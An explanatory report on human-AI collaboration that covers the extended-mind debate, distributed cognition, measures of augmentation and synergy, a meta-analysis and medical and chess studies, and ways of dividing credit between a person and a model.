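In 1962, though, it was easier to make writing worse than better, so the researchers tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." The first column of figures below gives their times. The second extends them to a 300-word memo, without allowing for thought or fatigue.

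| Way of writing | Seconds for the sentence | Complete 300-word drafts in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 24 |
| Pencil | 20 | 8 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 | 4 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, usual size | 65 | 2 |

The rows of the table differ only in how fast the writer can put words on paper, yet that difference changes her method. A writer who can produce 24 drafts can find out what she thinks by writing, while one who can produce only two has to work out most of the memo in her head first. The two methods probably suit different people.

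In the typewriter example, the machine itself only lets people write more words per minute. But a difference in degree in one part can lead people to reorganise the whole, and the reorganised whole may then do something new in kind. Whether a gain is one of degree or of kind can therefore depend on whether we examine the part or the whole.

The brick test illustrates Engelbart's theory better than it supports it, because it shows only that a brick slows handwriting. Engelbart suggests that a civilisation with no better pencils would have developed different commerce, government and even language, and he admits that this gives his theory only "a little intuitive substantiation". He also expects each improvement to trigger a chain of others. Such a chain keeps growing only if each improvement prompts more than one further improvement on average, and Engelbart doesn't estimate that number.

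Reorganisation isn't automatic either. A writer who used the machine to retype the same memo would finish sooner but gain nothing else. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which continues his work, describes a process in which changes in tools and human practices prompt each other, and people gradually adopt some innovations and reject others. A trial in the first week with a new tool may therefore measure only the time the tool saves.

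### Otto's notebook

Engelbart's claim was about performance. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further and argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including 0.2 seconds to choose the button. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit, as well as to put them in place.

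Suppose that an implant in the player's brain turned the shapes instead. Most people would count its work as part of her thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their general claim, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job we would readily call part of thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

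Their best-known case extends this from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto, because his notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her. If a man whose body and brain were exactly like Otto's had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, he would go to 51st Street. The two men would then have different beliefs although their brains were alike.

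Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of a mind. They point to three features of Otto's case. He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, he can get the information easily, and he trusts it automatically when he finds it. A fourth is that he consciously accepted the information in the past, but they doubt that this is essential, because people can pick up beliefs without noticing.

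A careful user of a chatbot deliberately fails the third condition, because she knows that it makes mistakes and checks its answers. She also fails the fourth, because she has never seen a newly generated answer before. By these conditions, an AI becomes more a part of a user's mind as she stops checking its answers, which may be true but is not a reason to stop checking them.

The pharmacy example shows that a tool can contribute to a result without meeting the conditions. The traveller may use the translation program once in her life, and she can't judge its output in a language she doesn't know. Nobody would call the program part of her mind, but it is still part of what got the dose right.

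### Being connected and being a part

Critics were quick to object, and Menary (2010) collects many of their responses in *The Extended Mind*, a book with the same title as the essay. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing being connected to a process with being part of it. They joke that a pencil thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, which the marks in Otto's notebook lack. Those marks mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them.

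Clark replied that nobody had claimed the pencil thinks. A single brain cell doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does. As for the marks, he imagined Martians whose brains store exact images of printed pages and retrieve them when needed. We would surely count those images as part of a Martian's memory, though they are made of the same conventional marks as Otto's notes.

Robert Rupert, another philosopher, proposed an alternative that accepts most of the same facts but not the surprising conclusion that the mind extends beyond the organism. On his view, which philosophers call "embedded" cognition, thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but happens inside the organism. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, a review of such theories, supporters of the extended mind count some of these surroundings as literal parts of the mind, while supporters of embedded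 cognition don't.

Rupert has two good arguments. First, human memory has properties that notebooks lack. People remember a word better if they came up with it than if they read it, and learning a new pairing of words can interfere with remembering an old one. An entry in Otto's notebook is equally legible whoever wrote it. Second, psychologists need something stable to study. They can follow one child for ten years as she learns to read, but if every pencil and toy became part of her mind while she used it, they would be studying a different mind every few minutes.

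Clark and Chalmers answer the second argument in the essay itself. They grant that the brain is a portable package worth studying, but they think what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can rely on it about as well as on his memory, and brains also fail at times, as in sleep or drunkenness. The first argument is harder to answer. Defenders can say that a notebook only has to resemble memory in its broad role of storing information and guiding action. But the two sides disagree about how close the resemblance must be, so the parity principle can't settle the question. A critic could even reverse the principle and argue that if we wouldn't call something mental in a notebook, it shouldn't count as mental in a head.

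The charge that Clark and Chalmers confuse causes with parts is easier to answer if we ask only what belongs to the process that produced a result, rather than what belongs to the mind. The philosopher Carl Craver suggested testing whether something is part of a mechanism by changing it to see if the mechanism's behaviour changes, and then changing the behaviour to see if the thing changes. If the traveller loses the slip of paper with the number on it, the two people may get the dose wrong, and when their conversation turns to the dose, one of them reaches for the pencil. So pencil and paper are parts of the process. A power failure would also have stopped the conversation once the phone's battery ran out, but nothing changes at the power station when the talk moves from the dose to the child's allergies, so the power station is only a background condition.

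Most claims about what AI adds require only that the AI helped. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert can all agree that Otto's notebook helped him reach the museum, and they deny only that it was part of his mind. Similarly, the claim that a team performs better with an AI than without it is about performance, so it doesn't depend on who is right about minds.

The narrower boundary matters when a person may have to manage without the tool. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses can calculate doses during a computer failure has to test them without the computer, even if they do excellent work with it, because a good result with the computer wouldn't show what the nurses had learned.

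### How a cockpit remembers

The American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins avoided much of this dispute by not starting from a single mind. His 1995 paper "How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds" studies how airline crews prepare to land. As an airliner slows, the crew changes the shape of its wings to keep enough lift. Each shape has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. The pilots look up the speeds for that weight on a card and slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the airspeed dial. They can then compare the needle with a marker at a glance instead of keeping the numbers in mind.

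The card, the markers and the two pilots therefore share the job of remembering. Hutchins concluded that even a complete theory of individual memory wouldn't explain how the crew gets the speeds right. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that the extended-mind tradition asks when a tool belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while distributed cognition asks how people, tools and established practices coordinate the work. In this second sense, "remembers" describes a job that gets done and doesn't imply that the cockpit has a mind.

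A result can depend on the whole in a way that examining each part would miss, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose each pilot misreads the card once in 200 landings. If one pilot reads the speeds aloud and both set their markers to what they hear, a wrong speed goes unnoticed once in 200 landings. If each reads the card separately and they then compare markers, a wrong speed can go unnoticed only when both have misread it, about once in 40,000 landings if their mistakes are independent. With the same pilots, card and dials, the second method misses a wrong speed about 200 times less often. Engelbart would call this an improvement in methodology.

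### Tools that produce their own words

Language models raise a difficulty that notebooks and speed bugs don't, because they produce material that nobody put there in advance. Clark doesn't regard this as a break with the past. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that remembering this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. According to New Scientist, he doesn't consider such extension good or bad in itself. He worries, though, that people who depend on online AI services will be vulnerable if the services become unavailable.

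His general point is plausible, but it leaves out when the help arrives. Otto decides what to write down and later reads his own words, whereas someone starting an apology email may see a program's suggested ending before she has decided how sorry she is. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins "midtended" for such cases, which lie between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's mind with a tool. The risks it discusses include a loss of authenticity and a decline in people's own creative powers. If the sender accepts the ending because it says what she meant, the program has saved her some typing, but if she accepts it because it sounds good, part of the apology came from the program. The finished email looks the same either way, so only a record of how she wrote it, or an honest answer from her, could show which happened.

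The machine could also be at the centre. Clark has written that the organism remains the core of extended thinking and "currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges the assumption that the centre must be biological, and considers machine processes that people extend. For example, a delivery firm's planning program might prompt a driver to photograph a blocked road, then work out new routes for the whole fleet. The driver would supply one observation, much as Otto's notebook supplies an address. The OECD's definition of an AI system already covers this arrangement, because it allows humans to serve as sensors and actuators.

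Otto's conditions fit some AI agents better than they fit most people's use of AI. A model's weights don't usually change between sessions, so it carries nothing over unless the harness stores it. If the harness gives the model a file of saved notes at the start of every session, and the model nearly always acts on them, then the file is constantly in use, easily available and automatically trusted. If somebody changes an address in the file, the agent will go to the wrong address, just like Otto's double. This is a practical reason to treat the model and harness as one system when predicting what an agent will do, whether or not we describe the agent as having memory or beliefs.

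### Choosing a boundary

There are at least five reasonable places to draw the boundary, and each includes everything inside the one before it. The pharmacy has all five:

| Boundary | What it contains in the pharmacy | A purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained translation network | Comparing two networks inside the same software |
| AI system | The network plus the phone software that records speech and plays the translation | Measuring speed and error rates |
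| One person with the AI system | The traveller and her phone | Finding out what a user gains from the program |
| Team with its tools and methods | Both people, the phone, the pencil and the habit of writing numbers down | Explaining why the dose was right |
| Organisation | The pharmacy business, with its staff, suppliers and rules for giving out medicine | Preventing the next mistake, and deciding who answers for this one |

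The human-AI whole can be any of the last three, so a claim about it should specify which people and methods it includes.

To explain a result, it makes sense to start with the smallest boundary and widen it only when something outside it affects the result. The program's speed is enough to explain why the conversation was short. Explaining why the dose was right requires including the pencil, but not the pharmacy's tax adviser, who had no effect on the dose.

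A test should draw the boundary to match how the program will be used. If pharmacists will use it every day, the test should preferably include some who have had time to develop habits like writing numbers down. The program's error rate alone would overstate the danger with careful pharmacists and perhaps understate it with careless ones.

Responsibility follows different rules, because a part can contribute to a mistake without being able to answer for it. If a wrong translation leads to a wrong dose, the program caused the mistake, but it can't apologise or pay compensation. The boundary has to include someone who could have prevented the mistake, such as the pharmacist who skipped the written number or the manager who chose a program that gets one sentence in twenty wrong. Naming only "the organisation" isn't enough, since the pharmacist and the manager could then blame each other. Someone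 has to be responsible for checking doses, and everyone has to know who it is.

People can also abuse this freedom to choose a boundary. The program's makers might credit the program when a conversation goes well and blame the users when it goes badly. If they count a correct dose as a success for the program alone, they should also count a wrong dose as the program's failure, even when the traveller forgot to write down the number.

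## Do people and AI together outperform either alone?

Suppose people answer 60% of a set of questions correctly alone, an AI answers 80% correctly alone, and people using the AI answer 75% correctly. The pair does better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, so it shows augmentation without synergy.

Write P(H) for the score of people alone, P(A) for the AI alone and P(H + A) for the two together. Then

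augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H),

synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A).

In this example, augmentation is +15 points and synergy is −5. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) use these formulas in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, to argue that an experiment needs three arms (people, AI, and both together) to show synergy. An experiment without the AI-alone arm can show only augmentation. Some experiments can't include that arm. For example, if an experiment measures how much students learn from a tutoring program, the program alone has no learning score to compare.

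Which figure matters depends on the decision. A hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis needs to know the augmentation, because it can't let the AI work alone. A firm deciding whether to keep a human checker needs to know the synergy.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. These may use different measures, such as essay grades or programming times, so the analyst first has to put the results on a common scale. Hedges' g does this by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the groups. If people with AI average 65 points, people without it average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, the result is 0.5. A correction for small samples multiplies this by about 1 − 3/(4n − 9), where n is the total number of participants. With 40 participants,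 g is 0.49. If scores varied twice as widely, the same five-point gain would produce half the g, so g measures a gain relative to the spread among people and is a poor guide to its practical value.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their 2024 analysis pooled experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. The two sets of experiments hardly overlap.

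| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 have an AI-alone arm |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A synergy of −0.35 puts the average pair at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 0.61 for augmentation and −0.52 to −0.18 for synergy. The synergy interval includes the 2024 value, so the table doesn't show that synergy is getting worse.

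AI agents did nearly all the work for the update. They followed citations to 15,495 records, narrowed these down to 420 papers, and extracted the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked samples of this work. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in 30 papers. The researchers also checked samples themselves, but they describe this as a sanity check.

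An average over such varied experiments is a poor guide to any one of them. Sampling chance accounts for less than 10% of the variation in each of the two results, so some pairs must have done much better than others. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences and found that people gained far more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner. The AI was mostly stronger in tasks that called for a decision, while people and AI did about equally well alone in tasks that called for creating something.

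Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Augmentation was greater when the AI explained its output, and smaller among workers recruited from online crowdsourcing sites. These findings are at most suggestive, because the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests and tested each feature separately, although the features overlap. For example, experiments that divided the work might also have used more experienced people.

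The synergy figure is based on less evidence than the total of 420 papers might suggest. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured augmentation, and those 54 may not be typical. Leaving out eight outliers shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. A little of the loss may also come from the definition of synergy. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher in each experiment by chance, and the pair has to beat that higher score. With 30 results in each arm, this alone would lower measured synergy by about 0.1.

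The augmentation figure has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. A standard method for estimating missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say the method can't rule the problem out. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review takes time, the results also lag behind the newest models. The experiments also don't show how working with AI affects people's skills over the years.

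### How a second opinion can make things worse

A hypothetical example shows how a helpful person can lower an AI's score. If the AI gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the person gets 70% right, and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of questions. The table shows the other cases, along with the same calculation for an AI that gets 99% right.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
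|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63% | 69.3% |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 29.7% |
| Only the person right | 7% | 0.7% |
| Neither right | 3% | 0.3% |
| Score with a perfect choice between them | 97% | 99.7% |
| Score if the person's answer replaces the AI's at random one time in five | 86% | 93.2% |

With the weaker AI, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would score seven points higher than the AI alone, while replacing the AI's answers at random loses four points. With the stronger AI, the possible gain falls to 0.7 points and the loss from random replacement rises to 5.8.

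Real people's judgment falls somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose this person overrules the AI in 60% of the cases where only she is right and in 10% of the cases where only the AI is right. With the weaker AI, her correct overrides add 4.2 points and her mistaken ones subtract 2.7, so the pair scores 91.5% and achieves synergy. With the stronger AI, her correct overrides add about 0.4 points and her mistaken ones subtract about 3.0, so the pair scores 96.5%, which is worse than the AI alone.

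Her judgement hasn't changed. To break even, she has to be about four times as likely to overrule the first AI when it is wrong as when it is right, and about 42 times as likely with the second. The pair's score and her benefit from having the AI have both risen by five points. An improvement in the AI can therefore increase augmentation while turning synergy negative.

The result also depends on which questions each partner gets wrong. If the person is right only on questions that the weaker AI also gets right, even a perfect judge can't score above 90%, but if she is right on every question the AI gets wrong, a perfect judge scores 100%. Each partner's own accuracy can be the same in both cases, so how much they could gain from each other can't be worked out from their solo scores.

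### What synergy requires

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this reasoning into exact conditions. They record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The pair and the AI differ in accuracy only on questions where one is right and the other wrong, so

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = (good overrides − bad overrides) + (shared errors fixed − shared right answers spoiled),

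with each term a share of all questions. If the final answer always follows the two partners when they agree, the second bracket is zero. The pair then beats the AI exactly when overruling it is right more often than wrong, a condition they call Human Correction. It beats the person exactly when following the AI against her is right more often than wrong, which they call Algorithmic Correction. Synergy requires both. If the AI is more accurate overall, a pair that beats the AI has automatically beaten the person too, so only Human Correction needs checking.

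This is little more than arithmetic, but a hospital can use it to decide what to count. It also explains why a fixed rule such as "trust the better one" isn't enough. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracies generally can't produce synergy. Synergy also requires someone to know something about the particular case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

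They applied the conditions to seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts. "Right advice rejected" is the share of cases in which a doctor who was wrong at first stayed wrong although the AI was right. "Wrong advice resisted" is the share in which a doctor who was right at first stayed right although the AI was wrong.

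| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 86% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 85% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 64% |
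| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 90% |

The last three studies show synergy, and in all three the doctors were better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the four failures, doctors who were right at first resisted wrong advice at least 85% of the time, so the AI had hardly intimidated them. The combination failed because the doctors also rejected most of the AI's right advice. Doctors in the colitis study rejected right advice just as often as those in the small-bowel study, yet only the colitis study showed synergy. In the colitis study, only the doctor was right at first in 635 decisions, and only the AI was right in 519. In the small-bowel study, the counts were 397 for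 the doctor and 534 for the AI. Similar habits therefore produced a gain when the doctors were right more often than the AI at first, and a loss when they were right less often.

Seven studies are too few to settle the question, especially since five used simulated AI advice and the spinal study, which had the largest gain, covered only 288 decisions. But the comparison suggests that a hospital that buys a better AI may need its doctors to change how they use it.

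### Chatbots and patients

The doctors saw the same pat"images as the AI, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a headache has to describe it first. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in Britain everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

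| | AI alone | People with AI | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | better than people with AI (odds 1.76 times as high) |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference from people with AI |

The odds in the table imply that fewer than about 48% of the control group's answers named a relevant condition. Across all four groups, people chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The chatbots didn't help people decide what to do, and people who used them were worse at naming what might be wrong, so there was neither augmentation nor synergy.

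The models' knowledge was lost in two stages. The models named a relevant condition nearly every time when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. Then people failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People included an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

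The models also made mistakes of their own. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The gap is not entirely the users' fault. The AI-alone score measures how well a model handles a case that doctors have already written up, but a patient at home has no such summary. Good doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. A chatbot that fails to ask has a shortcoming that a test on complete scenarios can't reveal.

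Cheaper tests without human users didn't reveal the problem either. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users' answers on the matching scenario were right. When a language model played the patient, 61% of its answers named a relevant condition, far more than when people did, and its results on a scenario didn't predict theirs. This casts doubt on the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to screen early versions with simulated users.

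The data come from autumn 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three tested. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would help real users more or would only widen the gap between the information the AI can provide and what people get from it. The participants also weren't ill, so the study can't show how people would behave when frightened or in pain.

### Information that neither partner has alone

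"Synergy" can also refer to information that two sources provide only together, rather than to a comparison of scores. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and is on when one switch is up and the other down, and off otherwise. Mathematicians call this rule exclusive-or. If each switch is set up or down at random, the light is equally likely to be on or off whichever way one switch points, so you have to see both switches to work out whether it is on.

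Information theory measures knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Here each switch alone supplies zero bits about the light, and the two together supply one. That whole bit is information synergy, because it is available only from the two switches together.

Two sources can also overlap, or one can know something the other doesn't. A method called partial information decomposition therefore splits what they jointly reveal into four parts:

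total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic.

Researchers can measure the total and what each source reveals alone, but these three numbers don't determine four unknowns, so they also need a rule, usually a definition of redundancy. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to whatever the less informative source reveals alone, but this can mislead. Suppose a code consists of two random binary digits, and two people each know a different digit. Under this rule, one bit counts as redundant and one as synergistic, although each person has only contributed a digit that the other lacked.

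*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts hold synergistic information about the outcome. This definition compares a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities compares a large model with a small one. The researcher still has to choose the parts and the outcome.

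In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but it is a gain over people alone, which this report calls augmentation.

More surprisingly, people also improved on problems that the AI couldn't solve by itself. The estimated gain was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.01. If that is in log-odds, the usual unit for models of this type, the odds of a right answer roughly doubled. Riedl and Rosas argue that people can't simply have copied the answer, because the AI didn't have it. On the hardest problems, people knew little by themselves either, so there was little for the two to share. They conclude by elimination that the remaining gain came from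 the interaction.

The conclusion is plausible, but a person or model that couldn't solve a problem may still have known something useful about it. A model can explain the right formula and then give a wrong final answer, and a person who spots the slip would be using a formula that only the AI contributed. Some people will also correct themselves just by looking at a problem again. Riedl and Rosas's definition would count knowledge that the AI merely prompts someone to remember as synergistic, so a colleague who only asks "are you sure?" can produce synergy too.

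Riedl and Rosas also report that people who were better at working out what others know and think did better with the AI, but not when working alone. This fits the study of patients, where people often left out information the chatbot needed. They add that people with none of this skill would get no benefit from the AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate is close to zero, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm.

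### More information, lower scores

A pair can solve problems that neither partner could solve alone and still do worse on average than the AI. The scores from the start of this section, 60, 80 and 75, could arise like this on a test of 100 questions:

| | 80 questions the AI can solve | 20 questions it can't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person with AI | 67 | 8 | 75 |

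On the 20 hard questions, the pair gets at least five right that neither could solve alone, a pattern Riedl and Rosas take as a sign of information synergy. On 13 of the other 80, the person talks the AI out of the right answer or misunderstands it. Overall, the pair gains eight right answers and loses 13, so performance synergy is −5.

The meta-analysis and the data on unsolved problems therefore don't contradict each other. In the decomposition used by Riedl and Rosas, synergistic information is never negative and measures what someone could learn from both sources, while a score measures what people did with that information. Riedl also tested groups of ten AI agents that had to propose numbers adding up to a hidden target. Synergy alone didn't predict which groups succeeded, and it helped only when the agents were also aligned on the common goal.

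If someone could tell the two sets of questions apart in advance, the AI could answer the 80 alone and the pair could work on the 20, for a total of 88. This may partly explain why experiments that divided the work did better in the meta-analysis. But it is rarely obvious which questions the AI will get wrong.

### Chess with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that kept getting stronger. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced a form of the game in which each player could consult a chess program. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won it, in a field that included grandmasters with powerful machines.

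In a 2010 essay, Kasparov credited the amateurs' success to their method. They knew how to question their engines and compare the answers, which made up for being weaker players. He thought a good way of working with a machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the machine. This agrees with Engelbart's claim that methods are part of the system that does the work.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and chess engines outperformed both the best people and the best machines in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Because this result comes from several tournaments, it is less likely to be a fluke. It is synergy in the strict sense, even though engines were already stronger than people. The players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than the engine's.

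Shoresh tested the idea by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human play, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. In principle, choosing well between their moves could improve play a lot. A network trained to make that choice, without any chess expertise, did it better than the expert. The "human" in this team was also a program, so the experiment shows that different styles of play can complement each other. It also suggests that software could take over choosing between them.

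As chess engines improved, the human role changed. At first, people handled strategy while the engine calculated tactics. Later, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov said the human role was increasingly "quality control". Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues that compared ordinary, human-with-engine and engine-only tournaments. In that comparison, skill at ordinary chess predicted results less well once strong engines took part, and skill at choosing, setting up and tuning engines began to matter.

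Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when an engine is far stronger than a person, the person has few chances to improve its moves and many to spoil them. The person paired with the 99% AI is in the same position. They think people can still be useful in setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions, but this is their interpretation. Only seven of the 84 groups of recent chess studies they classified dealt with synergy between people and AI, and none of the studies of language models did. So there is good evidence that the human role changed, but much less evidence on how much people in the new role still add to the result.

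People have also learned from the engines. In a 2025 study that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, researchers extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better on their own. The sample was small, but this kind of gain remains possible however far ahead the engine gets, because it doesn't depend on the grandmasters overruling the engine.

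As the engines got stronger, the people working with them ended up doing a different job that required different skills. No single improvement need have caused this change. A player's corrections stop being worth making once they spoil good moves more often than they fix bad ones, and weak players reach that point sooner than strong ones. Someone who kept overruling the engine the way players did in 2005 could start making the results worse without playing any worse themselves.

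## How much of a joint result is due to the model?

Kasparov credited the two amateurs' win in 2005 to their method. Someone else might credit their three engines, since neither amateur could have hoped to beat grandmasters without them. For many joint results, the question of what percentage came from each source has no answer, though several similar questions do.

### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrates the problem with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it is absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the amount of mortar against the number of bricks. The psychologist Donald Hebb reportedly made the same point when asked whether heredity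 or upbringing contributes more to personality. He replied by asking whether a rectangle's area depends more on its length or its width.

It is hard to divide a joint result between causes that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. An extra metre of length adds ten square metres to a rectangle ten metres wide, but only two to a rectangle two metres wide. Two bricklayers who work separately don't interact in this way, because a hundred bricks from one add the same amount to the wall however many the other lays.

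Researchers often avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation between cases comes from each cause. That question can be answered, but Lewontin objects that the answer describes only one group at one time. Suppose ten translators in an office all use the same AI. None of the differences in their output come from having it, even if each of them would finish only half as much without it. If five of them lose access, the AI accounts for much of the variation, though the program and the people are the same. Similarly, genes may explain all the variation in a trait, and a change in the environment may still alter that trait completely, which is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated.

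Lewontin instead wanted researchers to tabulate the result of each combination of genes and environment. Geneticists call such a table a norm of reaction. They can't fill one in for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same child in many different homes. Software is easier to study this way, since a laboratory can run the same model in as many harnesses as it needs.

### Questions that have an answer

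Suppose a person and an AI are given 100 problems. If neither works on them, none get solved. The person alone solves 20, the AI alone solves 30, and the two together solve 80.

One question we can answer is how much we would lose by removing each partner. Without the person, the number of problems solved falls from 80 to 30, so the person's contribution by this measure is 50. Without the AI, it falls to 20, so the AI's contribution is 60. These add up to 110, more than the 80 problems solved, because 30 of the solutions need both partners and are counted twice. Both figures are correct, but 60 is the relevant one if the firm is thinking of cancelling its AI subscription.

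We can also ask how much the result would improve if one partner got better. Suppose an AI drafts a usable answer to 90% of questions, and the person checking the drafts recognises half of the usable ones, so 45% of questions end with an answer that somebody uses. Removing either partner would lose all 45 points, which makes them equally important by the removal test. But a perfect AI would raise the result only to 50%, while training the person to recognise 60% of usable drafts would raise it to 54%. By this test, if both improvements cost the same, the money is better spent on the person.

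Sometimes people need shares that add up to the whole, for example to divide a fee. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953. Under his rule, contributors join one at a time, and each one's share is the amount the result gains when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of arrival | Credit to the person | Credit to the AI |
|---|---|---|
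| Person, then AI | 20 | 60 |
| AI, then person | 50 | 30 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 35 | 45 |

Each partner now gets what it could do alone plus half of the 30 that needed both, so the shares add up to 80. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, a contributor that never adds anything must get nothing, and each contributor's share in two jobs combined must equal the sum of its shares in the separate jobs.

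These are reasonable conditions for dividing a fee, but meeting them doesn't show that the result was already divided that way. The shares also depend on how we count the parts. Suppose we count the AI as two parts, a model and a harness, neither of which can solve anything without the other. Averaging over all six orders of arrival then gives the model 25, the harness 25 and the person 30, down from 35 when we counted the AI as one part.

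### One model in two harnesses

The best-documented argument over a model's share of a joint result concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves.

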